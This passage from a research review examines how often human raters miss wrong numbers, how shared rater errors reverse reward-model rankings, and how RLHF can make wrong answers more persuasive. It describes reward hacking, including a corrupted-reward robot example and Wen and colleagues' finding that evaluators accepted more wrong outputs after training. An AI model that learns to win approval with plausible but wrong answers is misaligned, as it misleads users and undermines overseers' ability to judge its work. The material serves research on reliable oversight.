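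Financial reports are much harder, because the reader has to find the right figures before calculating anything. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) paid finance professionals to write questions about pages from the earnings reports of large American companies, then tested other people on 200 of the questions. Two outside professionals got 92% and 90% right. Crowd workers got 51%, although they had good records on the platform and earned $2 per question. The two professionals agreed with each other about 93% of the time, and the crowd workers only about 60%.

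Most of the questions need only one or two operations, but it's easy to choose the wrong ones. One question asks how the number of shares vested at Garmin, a maker of navigation devices, changed from 2005 to 2006. The text gives their total value, $8,249 in 2005 and $9,413 in 2006, and a table gives a value per option of $9.48 and $20.01. The expected solution divides each total by the value per option and subtracts:

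9,413 / 20.01 − 8,249 / 9.48 = 470 − 870 = −400

The number fell by almost half, although the total value rose by 14%. A rater who looked only at the total value would accept an answer that said the number had risen.

The crowd workers produced answers instead of judging someone else's, so the 51% isn't a detection rate. Checking may be easier than answering, because a worked answer shows the rater which figures to look up, but it may also be harder to do well, because a rater can approve a plausible answer without calculating anything. A rater who can't work out the answer has little to go on except how plausible it looks and whether the competing answer disagrees.

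### Errors planted in spreadsheets and research papers

In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals, most of them accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to find and fix 42 errors planted in a spreadsheet of payroll, office expenses and projections. The professionals had no time limit and took 28 minutes on average, while the students, who worked during a one-hour class, took 36.

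The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. The professionals corrected 79% of the 26 wrong formulas, and the students 63%. For the eight data entry errors, such as negative values and numbers stored as text, the rates were 68% and 63% respectively. Both groups mostly ignored the four spelling mistakes and similar slips, which many of the professionals considered irrelevant.

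One of the errors was a missing zero in a formula that was supposed to warn the user when expenses exceeded 70,000. The formula used 7,000 instead, although instructions on the spreadsheet gave the correct figure. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula exactly twice, and those who fixed it spent 14 seconds on their first look, slightly longer than those who didn't. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic at once and so didn't read it closely. The students' lead may be chance, since 38% of 13 professionals is only five people. But the result shows that people who are good with numbers can look directly at a tenfold error and miss it, even with the right figure available.

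A rater only has to notice an error, which is easier than correcting it. Another formula took its value from the wrong cell, and 38% of the professionals corrected it properly, while another 46% noticed the error but corrected it wrongly. The 72% therefore understates how many errors the professionals noticed.

Pooling several people's findings helps, but less than it would if they missed different errors. Bishop and McDaid combined the students' results in every possible group of three and found that a group would have fixed 81% of the errors on average. If each student had a 58% chance of fixing any given error, independently of the others, three students would between them fix 93%:

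1 − 0.42³ = 0.93

The neglected spelling mistakes explain part of the gap, but the calculated figure is still about 89% after allowing for the different kinds of error. Differences in ability between students also explain part of it. The rest is probably because some errors are hard for almost everyone to catch, which makes them systematic in the sense that matters for a reward model.

An earlier experiment by Panko in 1999 had a similar result. Individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups of three found 83%, but the groups would have found 95% if their members had found errors independently. Panko's students needed about 45 minutes to inspect only about 20 different formulas, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) adds that working in groups helped most with the errors that were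 hardest to find. This benefit depends on the group accepting an error that only one member noticed, whereas a majority vote among three raters would discard it.

Studies disagree on whether expertise helps people find spreadsheet errors. Bishop and McDaid's professionals did better than students on formulas, but in a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which describes that experiment, reports that participants found 56% of the errors on average and that qualified accountants did slightly better than business students. Bishop and McDaid point out that Galletta's participants rated their own experience, which may have obscured the difference between the experienced and inexperienced groups.

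Peer reviewers of medical research found far fewer planted errors. In a study published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three clinical trial reports and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each report and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives an average of 2.6. Neither account says how many of the errors were numerical. Some may have concerned the trial's design, such as how patients were assigned to treatments, so the result shows that experts can miss serious errors, but not how often they miss wrong numbers.

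### Factual errors in AI answers

Studies of AI answers come closest to what raters do, but they rarely count wrong numbers separately from other errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some answers and uncertain in others. Crowd workers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

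| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers marked a factual error in | Researchers marked one in | Crowd rate divided by researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is roughly the share of faulty answers that the crowd caught, assuming every error it marked was real. Any false alarms would make the true share lower. As the answers became more assertive, the crowd marked fewer errors, although the researchers found more. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they had fewer errors. The complexity of the language made no significant difference to how often the crowd marked factual errors.

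The percentages are uncertain. The 300 answers covered five sets of instructions, so each of the researchers' rates comes from about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But the crowd marked errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones, and the researchers' own ratings give no sign that the assertive answers were more accurate.

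The crowd's rates also depend on how Hosking and colleagues combined the judgements. Each answer appeared in four pairs, and they used the most common of its four verdicts, so if one worker noticed an error and three didn't, the answer counted as correct. Individual workers may therefore have noticed more errors than these rates suggest, but a developer who used majority votes would also miss errors that only a minority noticed.

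The workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than two minutes and 50 seconds. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers, and check each answer for seven kinds of error. Their instructions were to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they can't have had time to look up many.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the errors that workers marked with the overall scores that other workers gave the same answers. A factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did. The workers also marked more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong question, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts, and a good one could presumably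 lead raters to miss errors.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found similar habits in people who evaluated answers from several AI models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and other qualities. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let wrong but well-written answers pass. The study is mainly about how people interpret errors and doesn't report how often they miss wrong numbers.

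In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. Most answers were about five sentences long. The researchers inserted one to three factual errors into one answer of each pair, changed nothing else in it, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. Three non-expert annotators then judged every pair. They called a tie about 18% of the time. In the remaining judgments, they chose the answer without the inserted errors 76.83% of the time.

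An annotator who noticed no error could still choose correctly half the time by guessing, so 77% overstates how often the annotators found an error. Counting ties, they chose the unaltered answer in about 63% of all judgements, the altered one in 19%, and neither in 18%. If annotators who found an error always chose correctly, and the others either guessed or called a tie, then correct guesses would make up about 19% of judgements, the same share as wrong ones. That would leave about 44% in which an annotator found an error. This estimate is crude because annotators may also have chosen for other reasons, such as style.

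Findeis and colleagues describe these errors as, for example, "wrong numbers, names, or dates", but don't count each kind, so the share that were numerical is unknown. In the one pair they print, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in one answer and nine in the altered one. An annotator who knew nothing about the tower could notice the contradiction, but would need a search to know which number was right. The 76.83% covers all these factual errors, so the rate for wrong numbers alone could be higher or lower.

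### Time, expertise, pay and something to check against

The studies differ in so many ways that their error rates can't be ranked directly. The table compares the conditions in three of them.

| Study | Who checked | Typical time | What they could check against | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | Three crowd workers who had passed a test | About 25 minutes per story | Official game statistics | About 91% of wrong numbers, if misses were independent |
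| Bishop and McDaid | 13 professionals and 34 students | 28 and 36 minutes per spreadsheet | Rules written in the instructions | 72% and 58% of all errors corrected |
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowd workers with perfect approval ratings | Under 3 minutes per pair of answers | Anything they could find online | At most about 21% of answers with factual errors, in a normal tone |

Time probably explains much of the difference between the basketball workers and Hosking's crowd, whose hourly pay was similar. The spreadsheet checkers who looked at more cells corrected more errors, and the number of cells explained about 64% of the variation between people. This doesn't prove that extra time would help everyone, because more careful people may look at more cells and also notice more in each. Time alone isn't enough when the task is hard. In a trial of training for *BMJ* reviewers, described in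 *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviews took nearly two hours on average. The reviewers who missed two thirds of the planted errors were not rushing if they worked at a similar pace.

The financial questions give the clearest comparison of experts and crowd workers, because both groups had the same pages and the same pay per question. Experts were 91% accurate, compared with 51% for crowd workers. Screening for general reliability was no substitute for expertise, since the crowd workers all had approval rates of at least 95% on thousands of earlier tasks. Training might help less than hiring people who already have the skill. The review of peer-review studies combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise.

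None of these experiments varied pay alone, so they don't show whether paying more would help. The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. The basketball workers, the financial crowd workers and Hosking's raters all earned a fixed amount per item, so anyone who worked faster earned more per hour. The basketball test offset this by excluding people who didn't make an effort, but an ordinary rating task has no known errors to test people on unless the developer plants some.

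A reliable source helps only if the checker compares the number with it. The basketball workers had to supply a correction for each error, which made them look up the real figure. But the professionals who missed the 7,000 limit had the right figure in the same spreadsheet. Raters of open-ended answers usually have a harder task than either group, because nobody has collected the correct figures for them and each answer may need several searches.

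### Whether crowd votes match experts

The people who run Arena, the voting site that the cake pan example came from, have argued that its votes are reliable. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a random sample of contests that visitors had already voted on. Each contest was between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each contest.

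The visitors' votes matched the students' choices 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the weaker model. The students matched each other 90% of the time on the Llama contests and 79% on the others. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most disagreements between students to questions with no single right answer. They attribute most of the remaining gap between visitors and students to visitors' mistakes or to factual errors they overlooked.

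These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the contests. In the Llama contests, visitors preferred it 81% of the time and one of the students preferred it 89% of the time. Two people who picked it that often, but otherwise at random, would agree in about 75% of contests:

0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11 = 0.74, or 0.75 with unrounded figures

The visitors and this student actually agreed 73% of the time. In the other three comparisons, the votes matched the students' more often than chance would predict, by between 5 and 12 percentage points. These calculations are approximate because they ignore ties. They suggest that the crowd can tell a strong model from a weak one over many votes, which is what a leaderboard needs. But a reward model learns from individual votes, and those agreed with careful checkers only moderately more often than chance would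 predict.

The study also doesn't report agreement separately for questions with numerical answers. Arena's visitors ask about so many subjects that a random sample would contain few questions on any one. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, and "Advanced Mathematical Concepts" made up 0.4% of them, so a sample of 300 contests would include about one on that topic. Numbers also appear in answers on other topics, such as recipes (0.7%) and medical questions (0.4%). To find out whether visitors notice wrong numbers, somebody would have to find the contests in which the two answers gave different figures, check which figure was right, and count the votes for the answer with the wrong one.

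## How missed errors become reward model errors

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random errors in preference labels shrink the differences between a reward model's scores, but the better answer still scores higher. If most raters share an error, the model can score the worse answer higher.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose that careful raters would choose the correct one of two answers 90% of the time, and call this share P. Suppose also that every label has a chance e of flipping for a reason unrelated to the answers, such as a misplaced click. The correct answer wins a label if the rater preferred it and the label didn't flip, or if the rater preferred the other answer and the label did. Adding the two probabilities gives the share that the developer observes:

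(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If a fraction e = 0.2 of the labels are flipped, the share favoring the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share s corresponds to a score difference of ln(s / (1 − s)). A reward model that fitted the clean labels perfectly would score the correct answer ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 higher than the wrong one. With the flipped labels, the difference would be ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05.

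| Labels that flip | Observed share for the correct answer | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The correct answer still gets most of the labels as long as fewer than half of them flip. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. A developer can also make up for random errors by buying more labels. For the same statistical confidence, showing that the correct answer has the majority takes about six times as many labels when its share is 74% as when it is 90%.

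Real reward models behave roughly as the formula predicts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 training pairs, and trained reward models on the results. The preferred answer's average lead in score halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for a small model (86 million parameters) and about 33% for a larger one (2 billion). The formula predicts that the lead will halve at 19% for pairs with a 90% favourite and at 25% for nearly even pairs.

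Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy in predicting the raters' choices, the usual test of such a model, by only 0.9 percentage points. But it changed which answer scored higher in about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell so little because nearly as many of these changes went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Random errors can also make superficial features matter more in a reward model's scores. In the small model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped.

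Wu then flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the labels on the clearest pairs changed the winner in 23% of test pairs, while flipping those on the closest pairs changed it in 40%. None of these flips specifically involved numbers. But two answers that differ only in one wrong figure probably make a close pair, so numerical errors may tend to occur in the pairs where wrong labels do the most harm.

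### Shared errors reverse the order

Now suppose that a correct answer gives a plain round figure and a wrong one gives a precise-looking figure. Say that 40% of raters check the figures and choose the correct answer, while the other 60% choose the precise one. These percentages are invented, but any split in which most raters choose the wrong answer has the same effect:

r(correct) − r(wrong) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

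The wrong answer now scores higher, and the reward model is still predicting the raters' choices accurately.

Collecting more data doesn't fix this. With 1,000 such labels, the correct answer's share would usually land within 3 percentage points of 40%. With 100,000, it would usually land within 0.3 points, so the added labels would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

In practice, developers rarely collect many labels on one pair. A reward model learns from features that recur across many different pairs, so it matters what the same raters do when precision and correctness don't conflict. Suppose that anyone who finds no difference between two answers picks one at random. The raters' choices and the matching scores are then:

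| First answer | Second answer | Share choosing the first | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, precise | Wrong, precise | 40% + half of 60% = 70% | 0.85 |
| Correct, precise | Correct, plain | 60% + half of 40% = 80% | 1.39 |
| Correct, plain | Wrong, precise | 40% | −0.41 |

A reward model trained on a mixture of these pairs would reward both correctness and precision, but precision more. It would pass a test on pairs like those in the first row, because it scores the correct answer higher when both answers look equally precise. The fault would show up only on pairs like those in the last row, which the test might not include.

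The calculation also shows that missed errors alone don't reverse the order. If 20% of raters check and the rest choose at random, the correct answer still wins 60% of the time. The order reverses only if more than 62.5% of the raters who don't check choose the wrong answer, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The studies of precise figures and confident language described earlier suggest what could draw these raters toward the wrong answer, though none of them measured this share.

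Majority voting makes a shared error worse, as in the earlier example with 11 raters, and the reward model learns the exaggerated result. If three raters each have a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, independently of one another, the chance that at least two of them do is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

A reward model trained on these majorities, which are wrong 64.8% of the time, would score the wrong answer 0.61 higher than the right one, instead of 0.41 higher. Majority voting also hides disagreement that might prompt somebody to check the figures. The three raters would disagree in 72% of cases, but the majority label is the same whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

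### Errors from the item, the person and the occasion

Survey researchers have long separated errors that belong to a question from those that belong to the person answering it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this idea to the labels that people produce for machine learning. They treat a label as the sum of four parts:

label = true value + item error + person error + occasion error

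Item error comes from the thing being judged and affects anyone who judges it. Person error comes from something lasting about the rater, such as a lack of medical knowledge. Occasion error varies from one sitting to the next. For example, a rater who normally knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is might get this wrong when tired.

Averaging over many raters removes occasion error, and also person error if the raters' tendencies cancel out. It can't remove item error, which is the same for every rater.

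A numerical error that nearly everyone makes belongs to the item part. For example, 85% of the Cologne students got the genetic test question wrong, in the same direction. The error about the invented drug Estatin belongs partly to the person, because it was much more common among people with low numeracy.

The framework describes item error mainly as ambiguity or difficulty, which doesn't quite fit base-rate questions. These questions have one definite answer, and people who get them wrong may not find them difficult.

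Chew and colleagues tested their model on 500 items in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Errors varied more across items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than across annotators (0.30) or occasions (0.22). But they counted a label as an error only if it differed from the consensus. They therefore missed any mistake that all four annotators made, and when three made the same mistake, they counted the fourth annotator's label as the error, even if it was correct. Measuring numerical errors that raters share requires correct answers from another source.

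### Estimates of noise in public datasets

The same problem affects most estimates of how many preference labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, software that flags labels when they conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
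| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures measure how often labels conflict with a model's predictions, not how often raters are wrong. A conflict can arise because the rater made a mistake, because the model did, or because the question is a matter of taste. A figure close to 50% suggests that the model could hardly predict the labels. Labels can be wrong even when the figure is low, because a mistake that raters make consistently is easy to predict, and software that looks for surprising labels won't flag it.

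Other estimates for HH-RLHF are also high, but they vary with the method. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the dataset's labels with the scores of eight leading reward models. For 7% of pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the label, and for another 19%, only one to three did. Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time, little better than chance.

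To find out why labels and reward models disagreed, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators re-examine 160 pairs and explain their choices. They identified six sources of unreliable feedback:

- plain mislabelling
- questions that depend on personal taste
- raters who use different criteria
- raters who apply the same criteria more or less strictly
- pairs in which both answers are harmful
- pairs in which both answers are false or irrelevant

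Mislabelling explained 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and most of the annotators rejected the original label. In one case, a user wanted ideas for a date other than board games, and the original rater chose an answer that suggested board games again. This group was small, at most 40 pairs, and the researchers didn't count numerical mistakes separately.

The method is also weakest when raters share a numerical blind spot, which is when the blind spot would do the most damage. Reward models trained on those raters' labels would all agree with the wrong label, so the pair would be placed in the group that looks most reliable, the 37% of pairs in which all eight models agreed with the rater.

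Asking raters to justify their choices may not expose the errors either. In Wu's experiment, each participant compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants failed to object in 91% of these cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected answer, which mistakenly described Lucifer as a planet.

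This result suggests that a fluent justification is poor evidence that a rater checked anything. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since ordinary rating software doesn't swap people's choices. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, and a few justifications clearly described the answer the participant had originally chosen.

### Tracing biases back to the labels

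Patterns in preference labels reappear in reward models, sometimes in a stronger form. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models and 2,500 of the labelled pairs used to train them. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time.

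The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time while keeping the content as similar as possible. The models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs.

A reward model can be expected to amplify raters' preferences somewhat, because it gives each answer a fixed score. Raters might choose structured answers only two times out of three, but if structure adds anything to the score, the structured answer will score higher every time the two answers are otherwise equal.

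A layout preference like this could also be enough for an answer with a wrong number to win. If 20% of raters checked the figures and rejected the wrong answer, and 65.5% of the others chose it for its layout, it would win 0.8 × 0.655 = 52% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the 65.5% comes from pairs that differed in many ways, including quality.

Reward models can also learn preferences that raters don't have. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the correlation between a response having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model but −0.12 for people judging the same rewritten pairs. The models disagreed with most human judges on over half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, so people largely shared the models' preference for structure.

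Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test precise-looking figures, but in their test of vagueness, the models tended to favour answers that made many broad claims over answers that made a few specific ones. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for precision. The evidence is limited, because the questions were mostly about research on language processing and a specific claim isn't the same as a precise number. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that reward models learn the precision effect found in people until somebody tests for it.

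### Changing the numbers

Researchers can test whether a reward model is sensitive to wrong numbers by changing a number and comparing the scores. Most of the available tests used reward models for mathematics, which learned from labels of whether solutions or steps were correct rather than from raters' preferences. Those tests therefore can't show whether reward models learn to miss the same errors that raters miss.

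In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers in maths questions with random ones but left the solutions unchanged, so the two no longer matched. The reward models' scores changed substantially, especially on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Deleting the question changed the scores much less.

When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem, removing the question lowered its accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.1%, averaged over four sets of problems. The model therefore can't be relying much on the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check for consistency. On this view, new numbers in the question lower the score because they don't match the numbers in the solution, whereas removing the question creates no mismatch.

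Some reward models overlook even a large mismatch between a question and its solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions and scored them with two maths reward models. A model from Skywork typically cut the score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model from Qwen mostly kept its high scores. However, the researchers had swapped the whole question, not just its numbers. The Qwen model did better when they inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, sharply lowering some scores but leaving many others almost unchanged.

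Changing the answer instead of the question is closer to what happens when a rater misses an error. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a reward based on a version of the Turing test, in which one model learns to distinguish another model's answers. The researchers changed only the final number in 100 correct answers to GSM8K questions, then made similar small edits in three other domains. The reward fell in all four, and the correct version received the highest reward in at least 91.5% of comparisons. But the altered number contradicted the working above it, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be why the reward fell.

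A consistency check would miss many of these errors. The answer that treats the two cake pans as equal in size doesn't contradict the question or itself, and neither does an answer that starts from a wrong population figure and calculates correctly from there.

Tests with planted errors may also make reward models look better than they are. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, has a section on factual accuracy. Some of its wrong answers came from models told to make subtle factual errors, and others from models that made errors without being told to. The reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers were natural errors of this second kind. An AI judge decided which answers were accurate, so natural errors it missed may have added to the apparent difficulty.

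Reward models differ in how accurately they score unaltered maths answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) reports that its reward model's scores for right and wrong GSM8K answers overlapped substantially, with some correct answers scoring below incorrect ones to the same question. To deal with this, the researchers built their test only from pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher, which removed the cases where the reward model was wrong. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports error rates below 3% after careful selection of reward models.

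A more direct test would take ordinary prose answers, change one figure consistently throughout each, and compare the scores that a reward model trained on people's preferences gives to the original and changed versions. Some changes would be errors that people usually catch, and others would be errors that they usually miss. If the score fell only for the errors that people usually catch, that would be good evidence that the reward model fails to penalize the others because raters missed them.

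### What noise-robust training assumes

Many researchers have tried to make training tolerate wrong labels, usually by changing the loss function, the formula for the training penalty. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that symmetric losses, one kind of loss function, preserve the correct order of the answers even when some labels are wrong.

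Let z be the lead of the truly better answer, and let ℓ(z) be the penalty when the label is right. If the label is wrong, the penalty is ℓ(−z). A loss is symmetric if these two penalties always add up to the same constant, K. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the average penalty is:

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

The last term doesn't depend on the scores, so it doesn't affect training. If e is 0.2 for every pair, the remaining term is 0.6 times the penalty from clean labels, so the same scores minimise both and the order stays the same.

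The proof holds only if the error rate is below one half and does not depend on which answers the rater is comparing. A shared numerical error violates both conditions. In the earlier example, the error rate e is 0.6 for pairs in which the wrong answer looks more precise, so the multiplier becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Because the multiplier is negative, training on these pairs reduces the average penalty by ranking the wrong answer higher.

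Other methods try to find and remove bad labels. Liang and colleagues repeatedly discard the examples with the largest penalties, on the theory that a partly trained model's predictions will disagree most with wrong labels. This works well when labels are flipped at random. With 40% artificial noise, the trained model's win rate fell by no more than 4%.

When most raters make the same error, the same filter would remove correct labels. If 60 of 100 labels favour the wrong answer, a reward model that has learned this split has a loss of −ln(0.4) = 0.92 on each label favouring the correct answer and −ln(0.6) = 0.51 on each label favouring the wrong one. A filter that discarded the 20 labels with the largest loss would therefore remove 20 of the 40 correct labels. The correct answer's share would fall from 40% to 25% (20 of 80), and after retraining on the remaining labels, the wrong answer's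 lead in reward score would grow from 0.41 to 1.10.

Pan and colleagues compare each label with those of similar answers and ignore the ones that don't fit, without assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. On three datasets with artificially flipped labels, their method predicted the clean labels better than 15 other noise-handling methods on most measures. But they acknowledge that it may fail when noise looks like a systematic pattern in clean data. A blind spot shared by raters would produce this kind of noise, because the labels of similar answers would contain the same mistake and the method would ignore the few correct ones.

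Developers can help correct a bias they already know about by adding labels that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. After training on them, a reward model disagreed with the majority of human judges on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. For numbers, such pairs would have a precise-looking wrong figure lose to a plain correct one, and someone would first have to check the figures.

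Better labels may improve reward models more than better loss functions do. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that modified losses brought no consistent gains in one family of models, though they caution that this may not hold for others. They then trained new models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million curated pairs. Their annotators had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts. On a benchmark of answers that are clearly right or wrong, a new model with 8 billion parameters scored 75.1, while an earlier Skywork model more than three times its size scored 61.9. The new model also had a different base model and far more training data, so careful checking can't explain the whole difference.

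People checked only a small part of that dataset. In the second stage, Liu and colleagues kept existing labels without further review whenever their best reward model was confident enough in them. If that model had learned a numerical mistake from its training labels, it would have been confident in labels that repeated the mistake.

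## What models learn from rewards that miss wrong numbers

Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so answers with an unnoticed error become more common if they score higher than correct ones. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no concept of fooling people.

How far a small advantage grows depends on the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the usual form of that penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example, 60% of raters chose a precise wrong answer over a plain correct one, which gave the wrong answer a lead of 0.41. Suppose that the starting model gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and the correct one 95%. If β is 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer grow by a factor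 of about 58:

(5 / 95) × 58 = 3.05

The trained model would then give the wrong answer about 75% of the time. With β at 0.05, it would do so more than 99% of the time.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described this problem formally. An agent moves between states. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward. A corruption function C, which can differ from state to state, turns one into the other:

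observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is. Everywhere else the sensor reads the true reward, so a robot that maximises its observed reward will stay in the shower.

The same description fits answers about numbers. Suppose that someone asks what happens to a price that falls 20% and then rises 20%, and that the observed reward is the share of raters who accept each answer (the shares are invented):

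| Answer | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| It ends 4% lower | 1 | 0.5 |
| It ends where it began | 0 | 0.8 |
| It ends 40% higher | 0 | 0 |

A policy that maximises the observed reward gives the second answer. Its regret (the true reward it loses compared with the best choice) is 1, the largest possible.

An agent can't tell from the observed rewards alone which are corrupt. For every world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces exactly the same observations. The agent behaves identically in both, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. They also construct easy environments with at most two corrupt states, where even an agent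 that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true rewards can have almost the maximum regret.

Independent sources of feedback on the same state can solve the problem. If at most q sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q sources gives the true reward. By this rule, five raters would be enough if no more than two of them ever misjudged the same answer. The condition fails when most raters miss the same numerical error. Everitt and colleagues had faulty sensors in mind, and they caution that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions.

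### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program that had to pass an average of 34 tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced each output.

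The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other came from a reward model trained on Arena votes. For programming, the reward came from the two-test stand-in.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
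| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

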